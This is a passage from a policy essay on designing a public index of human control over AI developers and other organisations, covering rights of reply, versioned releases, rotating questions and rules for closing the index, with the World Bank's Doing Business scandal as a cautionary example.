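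The rated organisations should have a right of reply but no veto. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, offers a partial model. It describes sending a draft report to the Bank's managers for factual review and comment. An index of human control should go further and send out only the evidence file, before coding starts. A hospital could then correct the number of staff who can schedule operations by hand, but it would have no score to bargain over. Because organisations will tend to correct only the errors that count against them, an independent reviewer should check a random sample of the favourable facts.

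The hospital would see its score on publication day, along with everyone else, and could publish a reply of fixed length beside it. The drawback is that some mistakes would reach the public before anyone noticed them. A company wrongly shown as having no working shutdown procedure could be badly hurt in the days before a correction. The publisher should therefore have to answer any factual complaint within, say, ten working days, and make its corrections as prominent as the original score.

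### Versions, rotating questions and closure

Each release should have a version number and stay online permanently, with a list of what changed and why. Without that list, even honest revisions look suspicious. In January 2018, the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, questioned changes in Doing Business's methods that had affected Chile's results. He later said he had seen no sign of manipulation. The Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained* nevertheless concludes that his concerns about the timing of the changes were well founded and also applied to India.

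A new method should take effect only in the edition after the one that announces it. As with changes to a minimum standard, the team should publish results under both versions for one year. This doubles some of the work and delays improvements, so the team should make an exception for outright errors, which it can correct in all affected years at once.

Rotating the questions would make them harder to game but would break the time series. Suppose oversight has ten questions, and each year the team keeps six and replaces four. Only the six can show a trend. If all the questions are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the margin of error on the trend is √(10 ÷ 6), or about 1.3, times as large as with all ten. With nine of 100 questions unchanged, as in the 2025 transparency index, it would be 3.3 times as large as with all 100. The organisations would also still know which six repeated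 questions to prepare for.

It is better to keep the questions for the core components the same and vary the checks behind them. Coders would ask every year what share of planted errors the reviewers catch, but the errors, the week and the offices tested would change at random. The team could add a few rotating questions about new problems and leave them out of the trend.

The designers should also decide in advance when the index should end. Doing Business stopped abruptly after a scandal. The rules could require an outside board to close the index, or suspend it until the problem is fixed, if the scores fail their main validity tests in two successive rounds, if anyone in authority alters a score outside the written procedure, or if the publisher can no longer pay enough independent coders. Such a rule might end a useful index because of one dishonest manager, so the board should be able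 to transfer the data and the coders to another publisher.

The index should never close because companies refuse to cooperate. Otherwise, the developers with the most to hide could end it by declining to answer its questions.
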